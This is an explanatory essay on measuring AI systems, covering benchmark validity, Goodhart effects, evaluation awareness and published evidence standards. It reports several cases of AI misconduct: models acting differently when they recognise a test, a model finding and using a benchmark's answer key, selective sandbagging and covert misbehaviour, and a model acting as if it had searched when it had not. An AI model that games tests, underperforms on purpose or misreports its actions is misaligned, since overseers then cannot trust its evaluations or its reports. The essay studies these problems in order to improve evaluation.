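Laboratories can compare their results only if they calibrate against the same reference. In AI, the reference is often a set of correct answers. Mari (2026), in *Framing Issues of Measurement in AI*, divides systems into three classes by how well defined such a reference is:

| Class | Examples | State of measurement, according to Mari |
|---|---|---|
| A: traditional machine learning | Spam filters, recognition of handwriting | Problems solved or well known |
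| B: generative systems that answer a single request | Translation, summaries | Hard and only partly solved |
| C: conversational systems whose answers depend on context | Chatbots | Very hard and unsolved |

For a spam filter, it is clear what is being measured, and people can label messages in advance. Mari identifies two remaining problems, both familiar from metrology: the relation between a message's features and the right label may change over time, and the labelled examples may not represent the messages the filter will receive, which is like calibrating with the wrong standard. For translation, an evaluator can calculate how close the output is to a professional's version, but another professional might have translated the text quite differently. For a conversation, people may not agree on any criteria. Mari adds that chatbots learn partly from human preferences, a process he calls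 unavoidably ideological.

Mari knew of no benchmark specifically for tasks that depend on context. τ-Bench Airline comes close, since it tests whole conversations against a written policy. This suggests that the difficulty of measurement depends more on the task than on the class of system. Cancelling a flight correctly is a clearer target for a chatbot than comforting a grieving passenger. But reviewers found about half of the airline tasks faulty, often because the policy and the answer key disagreed, so even a written standard can be hard to apply.

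Where people disagree about quality, evaluators can still define a narrower measurand. For example, they can estimate the share of experienced family lawyers in Germany who would accept a particular letter, with an uncertainty, even if there is no fact about how good the letter is. Other laboratories can repeat the survey. However, the result describes the lawyers' standards as well as the system, and it may change if the lawyers or their standards change.

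Traceability would also need something like a shared reference, such as an open model with fixed weights that every laboratory tests alongside the system it is studying. If a laboratory's result for the reference model is 6 points lower than everyone else's, its set-up is probably at fault. The comparison would reveal many differences in software and hardware that now go unnoticed. It would not show that the benchmark measures the right thing, and the same fault might affect another model by more or less than 6 points.

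### Tests made for people

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) compares using human exams and intelligence tests on language models to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Human tests seem to offer a ready-made standard because psychologists have spent decades calibrating them on people.

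Their main argument concerns measurement invariance, which means that a test works in the same way for different groups. In a simple model, the answer to item i is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the trait, such as mathematical ability, αᵢ is a baseline for the item, λᵢ is how strongly the item reflects the trait, and εᵢ is noise. A test is invariant if members of different groups with the same ξ have the same chances of giving each answer. Counting the letters in a word shows how invariance can fail. Almost any adult who can solve olympiad problems can count them correctly, but some language models that were good at mathematics miscounted, because they process tokens instead of letters. The item's baseline αᵢ was lower for these models than for people of equal mathematical ability.

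A human-like score on a personality test can be misleading. On the questionnaire that Sühr and colleagues discuss, the human average for each trait lies between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Half the items are reversed, so agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers the score for being outgoing. A model that strongly agrees with everything gets 5 on half the items and 1 on the other half. Its average of 3 makes it look like a fairly ordinary person, even though its answers contradict each other. A model that answers at random would also tend to score about 3.

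The strongest reply is that invariance matters for claims about traits and much less for claims about performance. If a model answers 90% of the questions in a law exam correctly, that is a fact about those questions, whatever goes on inside the model. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing models with people on human tests can be informative. Problems arise when readers draw the same conclusions from a model's score as they would from a person's. A lawyer who has passed the bar exam usually knows not to invent precedents. An AI system did invent them in an incident that Sühr and colleagues mention, in which a US judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing the fake cases.

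Defenders of human tests can also argue that researchers should check invariance item by item before discarding a test. Items that work the same way for people and models could form a common scale. But this check requires representative samples of both groups, and it isn't clear what a representative sample of language models would be. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals. Voudouris and colleagues propose testing one system at a time against the demands of the tasks, which avoids the need for a population.

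Replacing human tests with new ones would not remove the problem, because a test may also fail to be invariant between models. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a benchmark that includes 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training in law would raise a model's average more than extra training in chemistry, but nobody would say it had made the model more intelligent. Evaluators have an advantage over psychologists, who can't give a person the same test twice as if for the first time. Evaluators can change the order of the answers and run the same model again, or train two models on the same material before comparing them.

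### Real properties, useful summaries or artefacts

The arguments about objects, properties and scales are compatible with three views of what a capability score represents. On the realist view, capabilities are properties of systems, as fragility is a property of glass, and today's benchmarks measure them poorly. Voudouris and colleagues hold this view, and so would anyone who accepts Borsboom and colleagues' causal account of validity. If it is right, instruments should agree more closely as they improve, and a curve measured on one set of tasks should hold for new tasks with the same demands.

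On another view, a capability is a useful summary of what a system does, much as a credit score summarises how someone has handled debt. A bank can use the score without believing that it measures a hidden quantity called creditworthiness. Freiesleben's nomological networks are compatible with this view and share its weakness, which is that the predictions may fail for a system trained in a different way.

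Sceptics argue that a score is mostly an artefact of the test. If so, changing the question format, the scaffold or the selection of items should change the ranking of the systems as well as their scores. Desai and colleagues found evidence for this view. At least among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted agreement between tests better than a shared concept did.

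The answer may differ between capabilities. Multiplication is a good candidate for a real property, because evaluators can define its demands exactly and generate as many new problems as they like. "General reasoning" is easier to defend as a summary of performance than as a real property, since nobody has shown that a single property produces success across such different tasks. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, looks largely like an artefact when companies present it as a measure of bias, because it correlates more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

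Metrology does not require a choice between these views. JCGM notes that one approach to measurement is meant to find a single true value, while another only assigns a range of reasonable values to the measurand, and it states no preference. Under both, anyone who reports a number must specify what it measures. For an AI system, that means naming the version, the scaffold, the budget and the kind of task, which a developer can already do without a theory of intelligence.

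## When systems and developers adapt to the test

Measuring an object usually changes it very little, but testing can affect AI systems in two ways. Developers see the scores and change their next system to raise them, and a system may behave differently when its input looks like a test. A score can therefore be accurate for the test and still misrepresent what the system does in ordinary use.

### The measurement trap

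In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that once people know how others assess them, they start to pursue the metric instead of the goal behind it. This is usually shortened to "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, programmers rated on how many lines of code they write tend to produce long, repetitive programs.

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that AI evaluation is especially vulnerable. Their argument has three main premises:

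- Evaluation is part of the process it is meant to measure, because companies compete on public benchmarks and organise development around them.
- Under this pressure, a metric gradually loses its connection with what it stood for, as when benchmark questions leak into training data.
- In AI, little slows the process down. Elsewhere, people have to understand a test, work out how to exploit it and bother to do so, whereas benchmarks can feed directly into the reward that a model's training maximises.

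They conclude that stricter protocols and better benchmarks can reduce the problem but "cannot eliminate" it, because every replacement goes through the same process. They want to keep measuring, with institutions that continually check whether each metric still tracks what it should.

The third premise is overstated. Gasser and colleagues write that models adapt while evaluators are testing them, but an ordinary test run leaves a model's parameters unchanged. The test affects later models only if developers train on it or on similar tasks, or use the scores to choose between versions. A private test whose results developers rarely see should therefore decay slowly. The conclusion also holds only when the metric differs from the goal. A company that trains a model to produce valid proofs, for example, gets what a mathematician checking a theorem wants. A metric can also become useless for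 one purpose but not for another. Contamination inflated older models' scores, for instance, but barely changed their ranking. The argument is convincing for commercially important public benchmarks, but it doesn't show how fast a particular test will decay.

Gasser and colleagues compare the risk to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015. The carmaker's engineers had written software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran during the test. An AI developer could do something similar deliberately, but a model might also learn to treat tests differently without anyone intending it. The comparison fits ordinary efforts to raise benchmark scores less well, because a company that trains a model on thousands of mathematics exercises changes it for every user, and some of the change may be a real improvement.

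### Learning a skill or fitting the test

A student who practises on old exam papers learns some algebra and also what examiners like to ask. The best way to tell the two apart is to check whether the improvement carries over to tasks that require the same skill but lack the test's incidental features.

Suppose extra training raises a model's score on a set of Python repairs from 60% to 80%. If its success rate on new bugs from other Python projects rises by 18 points, most of the gain is skill at such repairs. If it rises by only 3 points, most of the gain is probably familiarity with the benchmark. The new bugs must leave similar room for improvement, because a real gain in skill won't show up on tasks that are far too hard. A model that improves on new Python bugs but not on Java bugs has gained a real but narrow skill, which supports a claim about repairing Python code but not one about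 repairing code in general.

Gasser and colleagues list warning signs that a metric is decaying, including scores that suddenly approach the maximum, shrinking differences between the top systems, and gains on a benchmark without matching gains in real use. Genuine progress can also produce the first two. The third is stronger evidence, although users may need time to learn how to work with a better tool.

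### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a system's recognition that it is being tested. The term doesn't have to imply consciousness, only that the system's outputs or internal states distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured the ability to make this distinction, not the tendency to act on it. They showed 12 models records of conversations and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about the origin of each. The models' AUC for telling the two apart ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and among the closed models, the newest from each company beat its predecessors. In 2025, other researchers had reported AUCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' work.

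These figures depend partly on the choice of examples. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, every model rated work by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so a different mix of real examples can change which model seems best at spotting tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic have compared tests with their own users' conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work. They also searched its reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to look for signs that a model recognizes a test without mentioning it. One copy of the model learns to describe the model's internal activity in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activity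 from the description. The descriptions are sometimes false, so percentages based on them are approximate.

| Sign of recognition | In tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 calls the record a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| GPT-5.2 mentions an alignment test in its reasoning | 1.2–26.8% of alignment tests, no capability tests | 0.018% |
| Claude's internal activity suggests recognition | 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, 16% of a test of destructive coding | Under 1% |

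GPT-5.2 seems to have relied mainly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Its near-perfect results when asked show what it can recognise, but they don't establish what affects its behaviour when nobody asks.

A model's failure to mention a test is also poor evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open models. Internal signals separated tests from real conversations in all six (AUC above 0.7), but at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of recognition. The paper also describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

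Measures of internal signals can also mislead. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that larger models can appear either more or less aware than smaller ones, depending on how the experimenter words the prompts used to find the signal. A model may also be recognising benchmark-style formatting rather than a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used prompts in which this formatting no longer indicated a test, and one open model's AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.51, about chance.

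### Effects on capability scores

There is little evidence that merely recognizing a test makes models more accurate. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) compared exam-like and real-world wording for mathematics problems given to GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model. The exam-like wording led to longer reasoning but no consistent gain in accuracy.

Recognizing a test can also lead a system to cheat in ways that evaluators have found in logs. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a case from BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred from the unusually specific questions that it was being tested, identified the benchmark, and found and used the answer key. According to Heidari and colleagues, this succeeded on 2 of 1,266 problems, with 16 further attempts. The two successes could not have raised the score by as much as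 0.2 percentage points.

A system that does badly on purpose is a greater problem for claims that it lacks a capability. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites studies in which leading models underperformed selectively when told to, and others in which some models did so as part of their own scheme. Repeating the test wouldn't correct the resulting score, just as it wouldn't correct one lowered by a poor scaffold.

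Neuropsychologists have a similar problem with patients who may be exaggerating an impairment. Some of their tests offer two answers to each question, so a patient who remembers nothing should get about half right. On a test with 100 questions, someone who guesses will get 30 or fewer right less than once in 10,000 attempts. A score that low suggests the patient knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. But a score near 50 doesn't prove the patient was trying. In the *Below-Chance Blindness* experiments, small models told to underperform tended to choose answers by their position instead of avoiding the correct ones, so this check would not have exposed them.

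### Effects on conduct

Tests of conduct, such as whether a model deceives people or follows harmful requests, seem more vulnerable. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems. Suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour, and adding reasoning about being in a test reduced it. Training meant to stop covert misbehaviour had also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the measured drop in misbehaviour may have come from the models recognising the tests.

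*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers weakened internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. But the intervention may have changed more than the model's ability to recognise tests, since a model less sensitive to suspicious content might also miss real signs of harm.

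Experimenters can tell a model about the test instead of interfering with its internals. In *HarvestBench* (2026), a game in which agents can pay to avoid running over animals, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of killing them fell from 19% to 10% when its instructions said that this was an evaluation. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate did not change significantly. Telling the models that their treatment of animals would affect the score had a much larger effect, reducing both rates to below 1%.

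Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Saying that a grader would assess the answer lowered this to 13.2%, and saying that the situation was real lowered it further, to 12.2%. The second result makes it more likely that both introductions made the models more careful by suggesting that the answer had consequences, rather than that the first worked because the models recognised a test. Models varied widely. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points, but only 21 of the 140 differences between a model's answers to plain and reworded requests were statistically significant.

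Other results also conflict. Heidari and colleagues cite one study in which stated recognition of a test had little effect on how open reasoning models behaved, and another in which it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. An unrealistic test can also make a system look worse than it is, perhaps because the model treats the situation as a game. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites tests of Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges towards misbehaviour reduced measured sabotage to almost zero. Because those tests changed both realism and nudging, they don't show how much realism contributed. Still, evaluators can't assume that every model behaves better in a test than in use.

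### People who know they are observed

Psychologists use the term "reactivity" for changes in behaviour caused by being observed. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research finding that people tend to make more effort, take more care and behave in more socially acceptable ways when they know that someone is watching. These changes can make a test better evidence of capability but worse evidence of usual conduct. A driver who concentrates harder during a driving test, for example, gives the examiner a better idea of how well she can drive but a worse idea of how she usually drives. Likewise, extra effort is useful in a test of whether an AI agent can repair a bug, but can distort a test of whether it usually asks before deleting files.

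The philosopher Ian Hacking described a slower process in which classifications change the people they classify. People who receive a psychiatric diagnosis, for example, may come to see themselves differently, and their doctors and families may see them differently too. If their behaviour then changes, the old description may no longer fit and doctors may have to revise it. Hacking contrasted this with classifying things like quarks, which don't react to being classified.

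AI systems don't fit neatly into either category. Calling a model "safe" or "good at reasoning" doesn't change its parameters, but developers train the next model to earn the label, and evaluators then revise their tests. Text about testing can also affect models through their training data. Heidari and colleagues cite an experiment in which models scored as safer after training on documents that described how evaluations are designed, although the models never mentioned recognising a test. This resembles Hacking's loop but doesn't require the model to have any view of itself.

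### Studying the reaction and allowing for it

A defender of testing can reply that scientists can study a reaction and correct for it. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the quantity that evaluators would need:

difference = rate in test-like conditions − rate in conditions like real use

An average score can't reveal whether a system behaves differently when a situation looks like a test. Suppose one system misbehaves in every test-like situation and never in realistic ones, and another misbehaves half the time in both. If half the situations are test-like, both systems have an average misbehavior rate of 50%, and adding more runs won't distinguish them. Evaluators have to report the results for test-like and realistic situations separately.

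Whether it matters that a system behaves differently in tests and in real use depends on the claim. One genuine case of deception in a test still shows that the system can deceive under those conditions. Test results give weaker support to a claim about how often it deceives users, and a claim that the rate is below some limit may be false. For example, a system that deceives in 5% of tests but 25% of real interactions would appear from the tests to meet a 10% limit.

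To estimate the difference, evaluators need tasks that resemble real use. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) measures the resemblance by showing a judge one record from a test and one from real use, and counting how often the judge picks the test as the more realistic. A third of the real records contain misbehaviour, so the judge can't identify a test by misbehaviour alone. But a model may still recognise a test that has a convincing setting. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that recognition depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to models. A model could reasonably suspect that such a task is a test, however carefully evaluators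 have built it.

Measurements on the road helped expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating, and records of real use can help test AI systems in the same way. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with users' permission, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. An unreleased OpenAI model then wrote the next reply. Automated graders estimated the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers later compared these forecasts with the rates after release. On all three measures of awareness, the simulated conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real ones.

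For GPT-5.4 and two earlier models, the forecasts and the actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst forecast was for how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. The method also doesn't suit very rare events, since a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of 1 million.

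Evaluators can also test the same ability under opposite incentives. Suppose a model answers similar chemistry questions in two tests. The instructions in one say that high scores will lead to wider use of the model, and those in the other say that high scores will lead to restrictions. If the model does much better in the first test, the incentives have probably affected its answers, and its lower score is a poor guide to what it can do. Equal scores are weaker evidence that the model answered as well as it could, because it may have detected that the stated consequences were not real in either test.

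Some evidence suggests that the apparent purpose of a test affects how a model responds. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that the open model Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its boundaries. Some of this gap may reflect differences between the requests, so evaluators should keep the request the same and change only its stated purpose.

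Gasser and colleagues recommend using several evaluators with different incentives, as a similar check on the people who run the tests. If a developer and a competitor test the same model separately and get similar results, neither company's interests are likely to explain the score.

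## Published evidence standards and how to combine kinds of evidence

Evaluators can check each other's results only if each reports what it did in enough detail. Official bodies have begun to set out what these reports should contain. Most of this guidance is voluntary and rarely specifies how much evidence is enough.

### Voluntary guidance

In January 2026 CAISI, part of NIST, published NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as voluntary and aimed mainly at technical staff who evaluate AI systems. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results.

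Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses NIST's recommendations one by one. The agency wants evaluators to quantify uncertainty, qualify their claims and consider publishing results for each item. It treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice, and leaves evaluators to weigh the cost of repeated runs against the precision they add.

The Princeton researchers would make repeated runs a basic requirement. They studied 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only marginally. Reliability here means working dependably, including when someone rewords the instructions. Current models may differ, but accuracy and reliability still need separate tests. The researchers add that an agent with 90% accuracy may suit a user who checks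 its work but still be unfit to work alone.

NAAIMES based its July 2026 guide for outside evaluators partly on NIST's draft. NAAIMES warns against adjusting prompts and settings on the items used for the final score, because the adjustments may fit only those items. As a rule of thumb to start from, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for adjustments and keeping 20–30% for the final test. On a benchmark with 500 items, that leaves 100 to 150 for the final test, so a 70% score has a standard error of about 4 points, compared with 2 points if all 500 were used. Evaluators who can make their adjustments on 100 items could keep the other 400 for the final test, which would lower the standard error to 2.3 points.

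The NAAIMES guide does not cover how to interpret results. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers based on Salaudeen and colleagues' framework, focuses on that step. It recommends asking what exactly a developer claims, what the developer tested, and whether the two match. For example, accurate arithmetic may support the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but not the claim that it is intelligent. Officials can ask these questions without training in statistics. The guide is not binding, and its users must judge how closely a claim and its test should match. They also need other checks, because a claim can match its test even when the test's answers have leaked.

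Evidence from before release can go out of date when a provider updates a model or people change how they use it. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report from March, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) discuss how to monitor systems in use. Spoiled Lunch's *NIST Maps the Hard Parts of Monitoring Deployed AI Systems* (2026) lists the report's six categories as functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. For the bug-repair agent, monitoring functionality might mean checking that it still repairs bugs after an update, and monitoring human factors might mean checking that programmers still read its patches carefully. The report describes problems but imposes no duties. CAISI leaves open questions such as how often to monitor and whether that should depend on the level of risk.

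### The European Union's requirements

The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show compliance by other means. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

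According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant developers have signed. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, and order a developer to restrict or recall a model. It can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission still prefers to start with informal talks, but it sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some of these requests concerned independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release.

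The Code requires model evaluations to have three qualities:

- **Internal validity.** The results are accurate for the test setting and free of faults in method. Developers can show this with large enough samples, repeated runs under varied conditions, close inspection of logs, and measures to keep test items out of training data.
- **External validity.** The results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Developers can document how the test environment differs from real use.
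- **Reproducibility.** Other researchers get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

Developers must also use state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what potential misusers of the model could achieve. The Code considers 20 working days appropriate in most cases for preparing, running and analysing an evaluation. Independent outside evaluators must take part unless the developer searches for qualified ones and finds none, or the model is no riskier than one already judged safe.

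The Code leaves much to judgement, with no minimum sample size, no maximum width for an interval and no required accuracy for a language-model judge. Its standard is often whatever is "appropriate" or "state of the art". This lets the standard rise as methods improve, but makes a weak evaluation harder to challenge unless it falls clearly below common practice.

### What developers disclose

The NAAIMES guide and the EU Code ask for overlapping information:

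| | NAAIMES's advice to evaluators | The Code's rules for reports to the Commission's AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Record the model version, provider, code version and all test settings | Describe how evaluators ran each test and elicited the model's abilities |
| Error bars | Report standard errors or intervals | No fixed form, but statistical significance is one way to show internal validity |
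| Grader checks | Compare automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample | Describe the scoring; agreement between human graders is one way to show internal validity |
| Logs | Keep full logs of the tested model and of any language-model judge | Supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |
| Outside testing | The guide is itself for outside evaluators | Include any available reports from outside evaluators |

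Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like, but too few to estimate how often an agent cheats. If an agent cheats in 10% of runs, the chance that five random logs include at least one case is only 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). It would take 29 logs to raise that chance to 95%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but the public can't. Signatories only have to publish a summary of the report with high-level descriptions of the results, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A developer can therefore follow the Code without giving the public enough information to check a score.

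Developers differ in what they disclose in their public documents, often called system cards. Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares disclosures by eight developers with the Code's rules on elicitation. It credits Anthropic's documents on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reporting flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and, for some tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, success in at least one of five tries. Readers can use such details to judge whether a low score might be due to too few tokens or attempts.

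Two more recent documents also differ in how far readers can check them. The technical report on Beam gives the number of runs behind its violation rates, so readers can calculate how uncertain those rates are. Readers have no comparable way to check GPT-6.2 Astra's gain on GDPval v2, because that test is internal.

A common format would make omissions easier to notice, because a blank field stands out more than a missing paragraph. In July 2026 NIST published a draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), with templates for describing models and datasets. CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation* reports that the templates are meant to make documentation more consistent and easier to compare. A template can't make a developer publish results it prefers to keep private.

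### When a second result adds little

Even with full disclosure, readers have to decide what several results show together. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method from August for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. The combined weight of the tests an organisation chooses depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason.

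A result supports a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a good report-writing agent has a 90% chance of a high score on a benchmark, and a bad one has a 30% chance. If the agent is equally likely to be good or bad before the test, a high score raises the probability that it is good to 75% (0.9/(0.9 + 0.3)). A high score on a second benchmark with unrelated flaws raises it to 90%, because a good agent has an 81% chance of getting both scores and a bad one has a 9% chance.

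Now suppose both benchmarks use the same language-model judge. The judge scores fluent style too highly, which gives 20% of bad agents high scores on both. Each benchmark also independently gives high scores to one in eight of the other bad agents. A bad agent still has a 30% chance of a high score on each benchmark, but its chance of two high scores is now 21%. After two high scores, the probability that the agent is good is only 79%, so the second benchmark has added 4 percentage points instead of 15.

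Combining evidence is more useful when the flaws in each piece are independent, and having different people run the tests doesn't guarantee that. If another laboratory repeats a benchmark, it may catch a mistake in the first laboratory's set-up, but any faulty items will affect both results. Changing the grader doesn't correct for leaked answers. Human experts and language models can also share a flaw, since good formatting may impress both. To find shared flaws, evaluators can compare where the items came from, which models might have seen them, who or what graded the answers, and who would benefit from a high score.

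Some new evidence is valuable because it removes a particular doubt. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen before, starting with models that process images and text. If a model already has a high score on an old public benchmark, a good result in this programme would add more than a good result on another old public benchmark, because leaked answers couldn't explain the programme's result.

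When methods with different flaws disagree, averaging their results can hide the reason. If 70% of an agent's patches pass the tests and maintainers would accept 35%, the average of 52.5% doesn't measure how many patches work or how many are acceptable. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches would be more useful, because they might show that the tests missed bugs or that the patches worked but ignored the project's style.

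### The bug-repair agent

Suppose a company wants to claim that its bug-repair agent helps programmers get more work done. The claim depends on several steps, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Evidence | What remains unsupported without it |
|---|---|
| Passing tests on many bugs | That the agent repairs bugs at the stated rate |
| Clean logs | That it worked out the repairs and would manage without a published answer |
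| Maintainers' approval | That projects could use its patches as they are |
| A controlled trial | That programmers save time |

The agent passes the tests on 350 of 500 bugs, or 70%. Suppose reviewers find from the logs that 20 of the successful repairs were copied from published fixes. That leaves 330, or 66%. If maintainers would reject half of those patches, as METR's study suggests for older models, 165 remain, or 33% of the original bugs. The company could then still claim that the agent passes the tests for 70% of these bugs, but could claim that it produces acceptable repairs of its own for only 33%.

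The agent may not save time even if 33% of its patches are acceptable. Suppose a programmer takes 60 minutes to repair a bug by hand and 10 minutes to review the agent's patch, and repairs the bug by hand whenever the patch isn't acceptable. The average time with the agent is 10 + 0.67 × 60, or about 50 minutes, a saving of 16%. If reviewing takes 25 minutes, the average is about 65 minutes, and the agent slows the programmer down. The tests, logs and maintainers' decisions would be the same in both cases. A trial can measure the difference, including effects that this calculation ignores, such as a bad patch that helps the programmer find the fault.

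A trial alone would leave other gaps. If programmers saved time, the company would know that access to the agent had helped in that setting, but not how often the agent's patches worked without a programmer's corrections. The programmers might also have accepted poor patches that cause trouble months later. If the agent had relied on published fixes, which a log review could reveal, the saving might disappear on private code.

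Extra evidence for one step can't replace missing evidence for another. Another 5,000 passing tests would make the estimated pass rate more precise but wouldn't measure review time. Uncertainty also builds up across steps. If four necessary steps are independent and each is 90% likely to hold, the whole claim is only 66% likely to be true (0.9⁴).

Some claims don't need all four. If a company claims only that its agent passes more of these tests than a rival's agent, it needs to compare the two fairly on the same tasks and show from logs that neither cheated. It can skip the trial as long as it doesn't imply that customers will save time.

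### How the cost of error changes the standard

A simple calculation shows why some claims need stronger evidence than others. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, G the gain from acting on it if it is true, and L the loss from acting on it if it is false. Acting is worthwhile on average if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means:

p > L/(L + G)

Suppose a customer is choosing between two similar coding agents, and would lose as much by picking the worse one as they would gain by picking the better one. Any probability above 50% that one agent is better is enough to justify choosing it. Suppose instead that a developer wants to release a model because it supposedly can't help with a serious cyberattack. If a mistaken release would do 99 times as much harm as a justified release would do good, the developer should be more than 99% sure that the model can't help. These figures are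 invented, and real harms are much harder to estimate, but a claim of inability used to justify a release clearly needs more support than a claim of superiority in an advertisement.

More runs alone can't provide the extra support because they don't reveal under-elicitation, so the developer also needs evaluators who try their own methods. The accuracy of earlier claims matters too. If evaluators had declared 20 models incapable of some task and later found a method that worked for two of them, they would need a good reason to be 99% sure about the next model. The European Commission requires a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and may take into account how accurate similar assessments have been.

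The Code lets a developer skip outside evaluation if, among other conditions, its model scores no higher than a safe reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks. A model that underperforms on purpose, or has a poor scaffold, could meet that condition even if it is more capable than the reference model. To reduce this danger, the Code also requires the developer to allow a wide margin for measurement error and to know of no difference between the models that would materially raise the risk. The exemption's reliability still depends on how well the developer brings out its model's best performance on those benchmarks.

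The probability p should depend only on the evidence, because a test result doesn't become weaker evidence when someone wants to use it for a dangerous decision. The stakes determine how high p must be before someone acts, and how much effort evaluators should put into estimating it. Keeping the estimate of p separate from the stakes prevents evaluators from exaggerating a risk because they fear the consequences of missing it.

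The publisher of a claim may not know the stakes for those who rely on it. A hospital might rely on a comparison that a company wrote for an advertisement. The company needn't meet a hospital's standard before publishing, but it should disclose enough for the hospital to see that the evidence falls short. The Princeton researchers point to aircraft systems, which must meet reliability targets that depend on the consequences of failure. An AI system could similarly face one standard for drafting emails and a stricter one for changing patients' prescriptions.

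### Strict standards and early warnings

High standards of evidence could delay warnings about real capabilities. Suppose an evaluator sees a model break into a well-protected network once. Repeating the test, checking the logs and arranging an outside review might take weeks, and attackers could be using the model in the meantime. A developer could also keep demanding more evidence to avoid acting on bad news.

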